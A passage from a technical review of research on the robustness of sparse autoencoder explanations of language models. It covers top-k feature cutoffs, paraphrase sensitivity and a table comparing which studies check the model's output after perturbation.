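To check that the language model had hardly changed, they trained a linear classifier on its activations to detect one broad concept, such as whether a prompt was harmful. After the adversarial changes, the classifier missed the concept at most 4.5 percentage points more often than before. This is weak evidence that the activations stayed the same, because they could have moved a long way at right angles to the classifier's weights without changing its output.

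*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the instability to the autoencoder. The paper studied a common type that keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring features. Suppose $k=2$ and three features score 3.00, 1.01 and 1.00. If a paraphrase raises the last score by 0.02, the third feature replaces the second, so half the explanation changes even though the activations are nearly the same.

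The cutoff is part of the explanation method and acts as a second decision boundary. In the example of the lender with two credit scores, the model itself had switched from one score to the other, but here the language model may not have made any such switch.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues measured how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For rare features in GPT-2, the share fell from 64.5% to 49.7% when they raised $k$ from 32 to 128, even though the reconstruction improved. The features closest to the cutoff switched off 94.1% of the time, and those furthest above it 0.6% of the time. Training the autoencoder to keep features in the right order across paraphrases raised the share for rare features by 8.8 percentage points. But some losses may be correct, because a feature for a particular word should switch off when a paraphrase removes that word.

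*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) uses a looser test. A language model writes new texts similar to those that activate a feature, and the feature's score is the share of new texts that also activate it. The model being studied can easily predict different next tokens for the new texts than for the originals.

### Which tests check the output?

| Work | What changes | What happens to the output |
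|---|---|---|
| Heap and colleagues | The language model's weights | Predictions become very poor on average |
| Korznikov and colleagues | The autoencoder | The language model itself stays the same |
| Janiak and colleagues | Activations | Checked through token scores for three pairs of prompts, otherwise through distances in the last layer |
| Finlayson and colleagues | Activations | Checked through the next token and its language |
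| *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* | Activations | Measured as a distance in the second-to-last layer, not as a change of token |
| Li and colleagues | One token of the text | Assumed similar if a classifier still detects one broad concept |
| Huang, Jiang and colleagues | The wording of the text | Assumed similar because the meaning is the same |

The average quality of the predictions doesn't show which perturbations were disruptive, because a random network can still match some of the original tokens by chance. Heap and colleagues' result doesn't depend on such cases, because they compare average scores for whole networks.

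The gap matters more for the text experiments, which treat a change in the features as a fault of the explanation. Li and colleagues could have addressed it with little extra computation by reporting the overlap separately according to whether the model's next token changed. They added the words "The previous sentence is about" to every text before reading the activations, so the token that follows those words can be compared directly between the original and altered versions.

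Another option is Generalised Explanation Faithfulness, which needs no class and which Hedström and colleagues also applied to sparse autoencoders.
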